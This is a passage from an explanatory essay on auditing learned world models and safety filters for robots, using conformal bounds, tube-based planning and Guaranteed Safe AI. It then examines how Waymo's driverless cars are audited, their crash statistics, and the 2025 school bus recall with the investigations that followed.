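$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\text{share of steps with } e_t > q \;\le\; \alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda}\Big) \ge 1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$$

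where $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ are the two error rates used to set the cap. On the real arm, both were 0.25. For a run of ten seconds at 15 steps per second, the bound on the share is then $0.2 + 0.25 + 0.11$, or 56%. The theorem thus guarantees, with a probability of 75%, that the error exceeds the radius on no more than 56% of the steps. That is too weak to support a safety claim, and it concerns prediction errors, not breaches. The case for the method rests on its experiments.

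A simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under normal conditions, the new filter succeeded about as often as the others and had the fewest failures. Cao and Bansal then delayed the world model's images or changed the length of its time steps. Under these conditions, the new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the filter of Nakamura and colleagues. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar and stalled. Incompletions also rose with the new filter, because the task policy had never learned to resume after an interruption.

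Cao and Bansal consider an incompletion less serious than a failure, since a paused robot arm can try again but toppling a vase is irreversible. That is reasonable for an arm beside a shelf, but a delivery robot that stops halfway across a cycle path breaches its limit as well as leaving its task incomplete.

In 480 runs, a real robot arm replayed recordings of successful and failed attempts to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. Under familiar conditions, all the filters rescued many of the failed throws. When the arm suddenly jerked the dustpan, only the new filter and UNISafe still rescued many. When the world model received images ten steps old, the best of the older filters rescued 50% fewer throws than the new one. Replaying recordings makes the comparison fair, but the task policy cannot respond to the filter's corrections as it would in use.

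The new filter can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong. If the first large error sends the robot onto the cycle path, the filter responds too late. Cao and Bansal describe the method as reactive and claim no formal safety guarantee.

### Planning with a margin for prediction errors

The most ambitious guarantee of this kind applies to the whole plan. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that works from camera images and keeps a safety margin to allow for the world model's errors. Its latent state $s$ contains the encoded image and the change since the previous image, so the state includes speed. Training pushes the encoded images towards a normal distribution, as in LeJEPA.

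Before the planner runs, it needs three calibrated quantities. One is a set of plausible errors for each step. If the world model predicts $f(s,u)$ after action $u$ and the next state is $s^+$, the error is $e = s^+ - f(s,u)$. A matrix $\Sigma$ describes how large errors usually are in each direction of the latent space. The error set is the ellipsoid

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\, e : e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e \le q \,\}$$

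and conformal prediction chooses its size $q$. To keep the chance of any error outside the set below $\delta$ over a plan of $T$ steps, Nath and colleagues use a rate of $\delta/T$ for each step. For ten steps and a total of 10%, that is 1% per step, which requires at least 99 calibration errors. They had tens of thousands.

The planner has to stay inside an in-domain region, which is an ellipsoid fitted around the latent states in the calibration data. A classifier trained on labelled images defines the limit. Conformal prediction sets the classifier's threshold $\eta$ so that only a chosen share of forbidden images score above it and pass as safe.

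The planner then looks for a path together with a rule for correcting deviations from it. Around the path it calculates a tube, which contains every state that the robot could reach if each error stayed within its set. The whole tube must avoid the forbidden states and remain in the in-domain region. If $c$ is the classifier's score, each planned state $\zeta_k$ has to satisfy

$$c(\zeta_k) \ge \eta + \tau_k$$

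where $\tau_k$ is the margin needed for the width of the tube at step $k$.

The corrections keep the tube narrow. Suppose each step can push the delivery robot up to 10 centimetres further off its path. Without corrections, it could be 50 centimetres off after five steps. If it removes half of any existing deviation at every step, it can be at most $10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625$, or about 19 centimetres, off after five steps, and never more than 20 centimetres off after any number of steps.

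The theorem then reads

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{states and actions stay within their tubes for all } T \text{ steps}\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

At each step, the error is outside its set with probability at most $\delta/T$, so the probability that this happens in at least one of the $T$ steps is at most $\delta$. If it never happens, the robot stays in the tube by construction. The robot therefore stays in the tube for all $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$.

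### How well the planner kept its limits

Nath and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on three tasks with limits, each with 35 random combinations of start and goal. A two-jointed arm had to avoid certain angles, another arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 centimetres, and two arms had to carry a rope over an obstacle. The table gives the share of runs that stayed within the limits, followed by the share that also reached the goal.

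| Planner | Joint angles | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits with tubes | 100% / 100% | 94% / 94% | 100% / 89% |
| Limits without tubes | 100% / 97% | 31% / 28% | 69% / 61% |
| Latent safety filter of 2025 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 37% / 37% |
| No limits | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 54% / 54% |

The comparison with the second row is the most informative because it isolates the effect of the margin for errors. The margin made no difference to safety in the first task but a very large difference in the other two. The older filter's result on the cube is harder to interpret because Nath and colleagues trained that filter themselves. Even 35 runs without a breach are compatible with a breach rate of about 8%, by the same calculation used for the clean records in Safety-Gymnasium.

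The planner took 0.36 seconds per step on the first two tasks and 0.65 on the rope task, while steps in the training data were only 0.02 to 0.05 seconds apart. That is too slow for a moving robot, although a simulator can pause while the planner computes. Nath and colleagues also moved a real rope with two robot arms, but they used a simpler version of the planner without tubes or limits, so that experiment provides no evidence for the guarantee.

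### Whether the guarantee survives the planner

The theorem assumes that the errors made during planning are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues took the calibration data from the expert recordings used to train the models, and argue that the robot encounters similar situations when it plans. But a planner's search tends to select plans whose outcomes the world model predicts too favourably, as with the three campus routes in the first section.

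Suppose 8% of the delivery robot's calibration steps were on wet leaves, where the prediction errors were largest. A bound with a 10% error rate can be smaller than all of those errors. If the world model underestimates how far the robot slides, the route through the leaves looks fast, and the planner may send the robot there for half its steps. About half of the errors will then exceed the bound.

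The damage depends on how much the mix of situations changes. If the total variation distance between the calibration errors and those during use is $V$, the guaranteed coverage falls from $1-\alpha$ to

$$1-\alpha-V$$

In the example, the share of steps on leaves rises from 8% to 50%, so $V$ is 0.42 and the guarantee falls from 90% to 48%. An auditor rarely knows $V$ in advance, because it depends on which routes the planner will choose.

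The in-domain region is meant to prevent this, but it can fail in two ways. An ellipsoid around two groups of states, such as left turns and right turns, also contains the space between them, where there may be no data. The region also restricts only states, so an unusual action in a familiar state can pass. In a test by Seo and colleagues with an unseen forbidden area, a detector based on states alone recognised 56% of unsafe states, while one that also used the action recognised 87%.

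The same problem affects the classifier, because when the limit blocks the fastest route, the forbidden states that the classifier misses may be the ones the planner rates highest among the remaining options. The theorem covers only whether the robot stays in its tube, and a classifier error can place that tube across the cycle path.

Three implementation details weaken the claim further. The tubes come from a linear approximation of the world model near the plan, and the proof has no separate term for the error in that approximation. To save time, the program runs only one round of optimisation, so its plan may not satisfy every condition exactly. Nath and colleagues set the error rate to 10% for the joint-angle and cube tasks and 40% for the rope. If these rates apply to a whole plan, the theorem's guarantee for the rope holds with a probability of only 60%. If they apply to each step,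 they add up to 100% or more over the ten steps of a plan for the cube or the rope, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

A plan of ten steps also lasts only half a second at 20 steps per second. The planner makes a new plan at every step, but a guarantee for each plan doesn't cover the whole trip. If a robot had an independent 10% chance of leaving the tube in each half-second, it would stay inside for a four-second run only $0.9^8$, or 43%, of the time. The measured safety rates are far higher, so the experiments currently support a stronger claim than the theorem does.

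An auditor can test the theorem's conclusion directly by running the finished planner on new trips, logging every prediction error and counting how many plans leave their tube. If the count is much higher than $\delta$ allows, at least one assumption is false. Recalibrating on these trips helps, because the errors now come from routes the planner chose. But the new bound changes the margins, which changes the routes the planner chooses, so the auditor needs new trips after each recalibration. Filters have the same problem, because their corrections can take the robot into situations missing from the calibration data, as Cao and Bansal note.

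### How many steps ahead a prediction can be trusted

Instead of bounding the error at each step, an auditor can ask how many steps a rollout can run before the total error becomes too large. Wang (2026), in *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, estimates this from two measurements: the typical error of one prediction, $\hat{\delta}$, and the rate $\hat{\lambda}$ at which errors grow. After $H$ steps, the estimated error is

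$$\widehat{\text{Err}}(H) = \hat{\delta}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} e^{\hat{\lambda} t}$$

Suppose the delivery robot's predictions are off by 10 centimetres per step and the university tolerates a total error of 80 centimetres. If errors only add up ($\hat{\lambda} = 0$), the predictions stay within that limit for eight steps. If each error also grows by about 22% per step ($\hat{\lambda} = 0.2$), they stay within it for five.

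Conformal prediction then shortens the horizon if calibration shows that the formula overestimates it. The formula never did so in the 50 audits that remained out of 75 after stability checks, which gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the rate of such errors. The estimated horizon was typically two thirds of the measured one, so it was conservative but still useful. The horizons were at most eight steps.

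The paper also shows that symmetry can reduce the amount of calibration data needed. If rotating the whole scene doesn't change how objects move, and the network is built to respect this, a bound measured in one direction holds in all of them. For one ordinary network without this property, a bound calibrated in one direction was too optimistic in 40% of checks across all directions. Calibrating in four directions reduced this to 11%. The symmetry must also exist in the world. A delivery robot may brake equally well towards north and south on level ground, but perhaps not on a slope.

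Wang calls the result a "distributional audit rather than a global reachability guarantee", a description that also fits the other conformal bounds here. They predict how often errors will be large in situations like those already measured, but they do not rule out any particular breach.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and verifiable world models

Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims for proofs instead. It has three parts, and *Pixels to Proofs* has a rough counterpart to each:

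| Part | Guaranteed Safe AI | *Pixels to Proofs* |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings | A neural network with a statistical bound on its errors |
| Specification | A mathematical description of which effects are acceptable | A classifier trained on labelled images |
| Verifier | A program that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model | A theorem about the planner, and an optimiser that looks for a plan meeting its conditions |

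The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop tools for this approach.

The main objection is that a proof holds only relative to the world model, and that model may be wrong. If the model of the campus leaves out wet leaves, a correct proof can certify a robot that slides onto the cycle path. A proof also does not reveal limits missing from the specification. For the very capable systems that worry Cohen and colleagues, the world model and the specification would both have to cover the behaviour of people and institutions, for which nobody has a comparable mathematical model.

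One reply is that the world model can allow for a range of outcomes, such as any braking strength above a certain minimum, instead of predicting exactly what will happen. The proof then holds as long as the real outcome stays within that range. If the range is too wide, however, no useful plan passes, which was also a problem for CAP. Such a model is also easier to verify than a neural network, because its assumptions are written down and an auditor can test them one at a time.

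Braking before the cycle path is simple enough to show how this works. Suppose the robot drives at speed $v$, its brakes respond after a delay $t_r$, and they then slow it by at least $b$ on any surface. It needs at most

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop. At 2 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and $b$ = 1 metre per second squared, that is 3 metres. A safety filter that starts braking 3 metres before the path will stop the robot in time, whatever its planner proposes and whatever its goal is, provided that the position sensor is accurate and the three numbers are right. An auditor can measure all three. If the brakes achieve only 0.8 on wet leaves, the robot needs 3.5 metres, and the certificate is invalid until the designers change the distance.

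## How Waymo's driving system is audited and how the results are reported

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The company reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. Most of the robots in earlier sections worked in simulators or laboratories, but these cars drive on public roads, where they encounter children getting off school buses. Waymo, outside auditors, researchers and regulators each address a different question about the system. Waymo argues that it is safe, auditors examine how Waymo builds that argument, researchers compare crash rates, and regulators investigate when something goes wrong.

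### Which parts are learned

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model, which the company calls a world model. Together with a separate checking layer, its parts correspond roughly to the components described earlier:

| Part | What it does | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor Fusion Encoder | Combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned descriptions of the scene | Encoder |
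| Driving VLM | Interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead, with a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini | Encoder |
| World Decoder | Predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car | World model and planner |
| Onboard validation layer | Checks the trajectories before the car follows them | Safety filter |

All four parts involve machine learning. Waymo also trains the driving software by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The car runs smaller networks trained to imitate larger ones, so test results for the larger networks do not automatically apply to the car.

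The system is a model-based planner if its World Decoder compares the predicted results of different actions, but Waymo's posts do not describe such a comparison. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows driving actions and predictions about other road users as separate outputs of the decoder, which leaves open whether the predictions change with the action being considered. The system fits the definition in part because it learns to predict its surroundings and uses the predictions to drive, but the published design looks more like a trained policy with a safety filter than like PlaNet's search.

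Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that the validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and calls it a "hard backstop". The layer is itself AI-based, and the World Decoder also produces signals for validating trajectories. If the layer relies on those signals to detect whether a bus has its stop arm out, an error in the network could cause mistakes in both the driving software and the layer.

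Besides its learned descriptions, the network produces a list of objects, their properties and the lanes of the road. This helps an auditor because people can read these outputs, unlike PlaNet's latent states.

Waymo adapts the same Foundation Model to drive, simulate traffic, and find faults in the driving. It calls the version that finds faults the Critic, and warns that without a good one, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". A Critic built from the same model reduces this risk only partly, because the Critic and the driving software may share a blind spot, as the campus robot and its simulator did with wet leaves.

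### The safety case and the decision to release

The top-level claim of Waymo's safety case is that its cars drive without unreasonable risk. Testing this claim requires more specific criteria, because it doesn't define how much risk is reasonable. Waymo (2025) announced a paper that lists the twelve acceptance criteria the company applies before deployment and describes who decides.

The claim applies only within an operating domain, which specifies where and under what conditions the cars may drive. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles must approve this domain. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0002* (2024) describes one expansion of the domain. In January 2024, the department allowed Waymo to expand into parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula. Waymo then asked a second authority, the California Public Utilities Commission, to approve an updated passenger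 safety plan.

Waymo tests its driving system in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). On a closed course, engineers can stage a dangerous situation without endangering the public. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes tests of the system's ability to avoid collisions in defined traffic scenarios. Simulation covers far more driving than the roads do. Waymo's Critic examines millions of road miles per week and tens of billions of simulated ones. Unlike traffic in a replayed recording, the simulated traffic reacts to the car, so a late swerve affects what other road users do.

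Since February 2026, Waymo has also had a generative simulator, the Waymo World Model. In an example from Waymo (2026), the simulator starts from a real event and generates camera and lidar images of a car coming the wrong way down the road. Like any learned simulator, it needs checks such as a comparison with real outcomes.

Waymo releases software when its tests support a finding that it is ready. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company then monitors whether the cars perform as well as expected on the metrics used to approve the release. Outsiders cannot repeat the decision because Waymo has published its method for building a safety case but not the safety case itself. A spokesperson told The Verge in 2023 that companies typically share a safety case's arguments and evidence with regulators, since this material often contains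 sensitive information.

### What the outside auditors examined

Waymo has published the results of three reviews by TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company. Waymo (2024) covers the review of its programme for working with police, fire and ambulance crews. Waymo (2025) covers audits of its safety case programme and of remote assistance, in which a person at a distance answers questions that a car sends in unusual situations.

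TÜV SÜD reviewed the written policies for Waymo's safety case programme, including how Waymo formulates claims, finds evidence and manages the process. The auditors also interviewed staff to see whether they followed the policies. They assessed the programme against ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance arguments, and a best-practice guide for assessing safety cases published by AVSC, an industry consortium. Waymo reports that its programme meets the standard's requirements and follows all of the guide.

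The audit of remote assistance covered training and daily practice, and included a visit lasting several days. TÜV SÜD found that both the policies and practices followed another AVSC guide. Waymo's account does not include a figure for how often the remote staff answer correctly.

These audits of Waymo's processes support the claim that it builds its safety case in an orderly way, but a company can follow a good procedure and still reach a false conclusion about its cars. In its announcement, Waymo names no software version and reports no driving tests. Because the announcement comes from the audited company, readers learn the auditor's verdict but not which weaknesses, if any, the auditor noted.

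TÜV SÜD is separate from Waymo, so its audits are more independent than an internal review. However, an audit based largely on policy documents and staff interviews relies heavily on the company's word, which lowers its place on Brundage and colleagues' scale of assurance.

### How the crash rate compares with human drivers

Crash statistics measure how the cars behave, regardless of the procedures behind that behavior. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison in this series. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and sorts crashes into eleven types. The human benchmark comes from state mileage data and police-reported crashes.

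*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises this study and an earlier one by the same group. Over 7.1 million miles, crashes with any reported injury were 80% less frequent than the human benchmark, and police-reported crashes were 55% less frequent. In the longer study, collisions between vehicles at intersections fell most, and injury crashes that involved only the Waymo car also fell significantly.

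Outside researchers have since found similar results. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Part of that gap may come from differences in which crashes must be reported to the police.

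Newer figures from Waymo cover more miles but have not been peer reviewed. For the 170 million miles up to December 2025, Tsui gives crash reductions of 82% to 92%, depending on severity.

Such percentages need an interval, especially for rare and severe crashes. Suppose human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over a certain distance and the driverless cars had three, a reduction of 85%. A count of three is compatible with a true average between about 0.6 and 8.8, so the real reduction could be from 56% to 97%. With ten times the distance and the same proportions, the range would narrow to about 79% to 90%.

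The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers is strong, because company researchers and outsiders both find fewer crashes and roughly agree on how many fewer. But the crash rates are averaged over all kinds of driving, and they leave out violations that don't cause a crash, such as illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone.

### The school bus recall

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this rule. Waymo explained the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

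| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the bus retracts its stop arm |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on a software change outside the normal schedule |
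| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the change in all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 driving systems |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a school bus in Austin after a remote agent gives a wrong answer |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query to examine whether the change was adequate |

The software had a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The feature existed before August but had not caused this behaviour then. After the change in prediction, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the road.

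Two rules therefore conflicted, and the software followed the wrong one. Of the six stages introduced in the first section, the new predictions belong to S3 and the priority between the rules belongs to S4. Waymo corrected the priority, so the software no longer puts clearing the road above staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The recall report does not establish whether the new predictions were wrong. They may have been more accurate on average and still have exposed a flaw in a rule that had rarely mattered until then.

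The report also does not mention the onboard validation layer, which Waymo says checks trajectories against traffic laws. An auditor would want to know whether the layer lacked the school bus rule, failed to recognise the situation, or was not yet in use in this form.

NHTSA learned of the problem from the media. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September. The car stopped for the bus, then drove around its front and along its left side while students were getting off. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles per week, NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

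The Austin school district had better data because its buses carry cameras. In an email of 24 November (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025), Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 violations listed by the district. She asked whether Waymo would stop driving at school times, as the district had requested. The Robot Report said five of the 19 happened after Waymo said it had updated the software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo issued the recall but kept driving at those times.

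### Violations after the fix

The 12 January incident had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

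The November change could not have prevented this, because the car was given wrong information. Waymo says that its cars do not rely solely on such answers and remain in control at all times. The car had stopped correctly on its own, then moved off after receiving the answer. If it still detected the lights or the stop arms, a simple safeguard would be to let a remote agent tell it to keep waiting but not let the agent overrule that detection.

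Earlier records also suggest more than one cause. Waymo dates the first known case of the fault to 22 September, but the Austin district has videos of violations going back to the first week of classes in August, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. By the time of that report, Austin's count had risen to 23. Any violations in May cannot have come from software released in August, so a fix for that release would not have removed their cause.

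The matter was still open in November 2026. NHTSA had begun examining 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

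The later incidents show that the fix did not end the violations, but the fact that most incidents came after the fix does not tell us whether it reduced the rate. Suppose the cars committed 20 violations in the ten school weeks before the fix and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the violations would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from two to one. Calculating the actual change requires the number of violations and of encounters with stopped buses in each period. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the public filing marks the total count as confidential.

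Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. A citation requires someone to record the violation, report it and issue a fine, so violations may still have occurred during the period without citations. That period also includes the summer holidays.

### Which evidence could have revealed the fault earlier

The fault could not have shown up in the crash record, because according to Waymo it caused no collisions. An audit of the safety case programme might not have found it either, since a release can contain a fault even when the procedures are in order.

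Simulation was the first real opportunity to catch the fault. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all from the seven weeks between 25 September and 14 November. Its safety chief told a local station in January that the cars meet thousands of school buses per week. If that means 2,000, the cars met about 14,000 buses in those seven weeks, or about 1,200 for each citation. About 3,600 simulated encounters, a small number for a company that simulates billions of miles, would then have had a 95% chance of producing at least one such violation.

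Perhaps the tests before the August release contained too few school buses, or the simulated buses did not trigger the new predictions as real ones did, or the car drove on in the simulator and the Critic was not configured to count this as a failure. Each problem needs a different remedy. An auditor could identify which one occurred by running the August software on recorded bus encounters and checking the predicted intentions, the chosen trajectory and whether the Critic recorded a failure.

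The comparison has to include the previous release, because a few violations in a test of the new version alone might look like rare exceptions. If the old version stays put in the same encounters, the change in prediction is the likely cause.

Monitoring on the road then detected the problem, but slowly. It picked up the event of 22 September, and in October Waymo's engineers noticed that the rate of such events had risen. Waymo decided to change the software 38 days after that first event and took another 18 days to update every affected car. At 2,000 encounters per week and one violation per 1,200 encounters, the fleet would have had about a 96% chance of at least one violation within two weeks. A rule requiring a review after the first confirmed violation would therefore probably have triggered one soon after the broad deployment in mid-September.

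The school bus cameras provided the most independent evidence because they recorded violations whether or not Waymo's software recognised the bus. Routinely comparing the districts' videos with the cars' logs would have shown missed violations as well as known ones. Waymo later collected data on different light patterns with the Austin district, according to a company statement quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*.

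In the same statement, Waymo pointed out that its cars have one twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as human drivers do. Koopman, a safety engineer, objects that this does not excuse repeated violations around school children. The statistic is evidence about whether the cars are safer overall, but not about whether they keep to this limit, since it would have been almost the same in the autumn of 2025 if the fault had never existed.

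Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers would also make the limit rather weak. In the January incident, five vehicles besides the Waymo car passed the same bus. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding on the recall. That comparison is a sensible way to judge the urgency, but Texas law does not allow a driver to pass a bus because others do.

### What regulators require

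NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report certain crashes. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). The order does not always cover school bus violations without a crash, which helps to explain why NHTSA first heard of Waymo's violations from the media.

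Once an investigation is open, the regulator can demand far more. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked for:

- the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus
- the exact software version in each incident
- video of each incident, alongside the car's planned paths and the predicted trajectories of other road users
- an explanation of the decision that led to each violation
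- the tests Waymo had run on this behaviour, with drafts and the criteria it had used
- the criteria by which the software or a remote agent may decide to pass a stopped bus

This is close to the record an auditor of a planner needs. With the planned path and the predictions next to the video, NHTSA can tell whether the car failed to recognise a bus or recognised it and passed anyway. NHTSA asked about remote agents more than five weeks before the wrong answer in Austin. Companies that refuse to reply can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

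In Europe, manufacturers need type approval before a vehicle reaches the road. The rules for approval include UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping and was adopted in 2020 by a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles. The EU regulation provides for an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning its procedures for managing safety from design to operation, and for reports on vehicles in service.

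*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that the EU and UN regulations both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, as Waymo does, and take human driving as the baseline. Only the EU regulation ties the acceptable risk to the operating domain. The review also finds it unclear how authorities should deal with aspects of safety that accident statistics do not capture. One example is passing a school bus without a collision.

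A European audit could reveal before approval that a manufacturer has no procedure for retesting how its system behaves around school buses after a change to the prediction software. If the manufacturer has a procedure but the test misses the fault, the authority depends on reports of what vehicles do on the road, as NHTSA does. Those reports help the authority check a limit such as stopping for school buses only if they cover violations as well as crashes.

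Regulators and companies can also restrict the operating domain while they look for a repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a Waymo car encountering a flooded road on 20 April 2026. Waymo then tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall (2026). In another recall, over cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways, Waymo restricted freeway driving until new software was ready, according to NHTSA. The Austin district similarly asked Waymo to stay off the roads at school times. Such a restriction stops the breach even if nobody understands its cause, and an auditor can verify it from where and when the cars drove.

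### What a usable audit report contains

The gaps in the published audits and the questions in NHTSA's letter together suggest what a report on one limit should contain. The entries in this table are an invented example for school buses in Austin:

| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The cars stay stopped for a school bus with its stop arm out in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters |
| Mandate | The Texas law on school buses, with no exception for clearing the road or for a remote agent's answer |
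| System version | The software release, the maps, and the questions and instructions that remote agents see |
| Access | The cars' logs with planned paths and predictions, and the district's bus videos; no access to network weights |
| Tests run | 3,000 encounters on school days, drawn at random from the bus videos |
| Tests not run | Darkness, heavy rain, and buses with unusual light patterns |
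| Result | No violations; 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000 |
| Independence | The district supplied the videos and the auditor chose the encounters; Waymo paid for the audit |
| Reasons for a new audit | A change to prediction, rule priorities or remote assistance; a new city; any confirmed violation |

The row on system version includes remote assistance because the January violation depended on a person's answer. An audit of the software alone may certify a car that stops correctly but then drives on when someone tells it to. The mandate also has to rule out exceptions explicitly, because the rule about clearing the road was reasonable in itself and nobody had given it a lower priority.

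A report should list the tests that nobody ran. Otherwise, a reader who sees "school buses" will assume that the tests covered all of them. A reader could also mistake TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's safety case programme for a test of the cars.

Even a violation rate that seems low may allow frequent violations. At 2,000 encounters per week, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means two violations per week. To support a claim of at most one violation in a 36-week school year, the rate would have to be below 1 in 72,000. An auditor would need about 216,000 encounters without a violation to show this with 95% confidence, and the fleet would take three school years to collect them. Waymo changes its software much more often than every three years, so evidence from the road will always be partly out of date.

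The auditor can still use evidence from earlier releases after showing that the relevant parts have not changed. For this limit, that would be easiest if one small component prevented the car from moving while a stop arm is out, and Waymo kept that component the same across releases. The auditor could then test the component on every recorded bus encounter and separately examine how reliably the car detects stop arms. If a release changed only the predictions, the auditor would not need to retest the component, but any change to how the car detects buses would mean retesting that detection.
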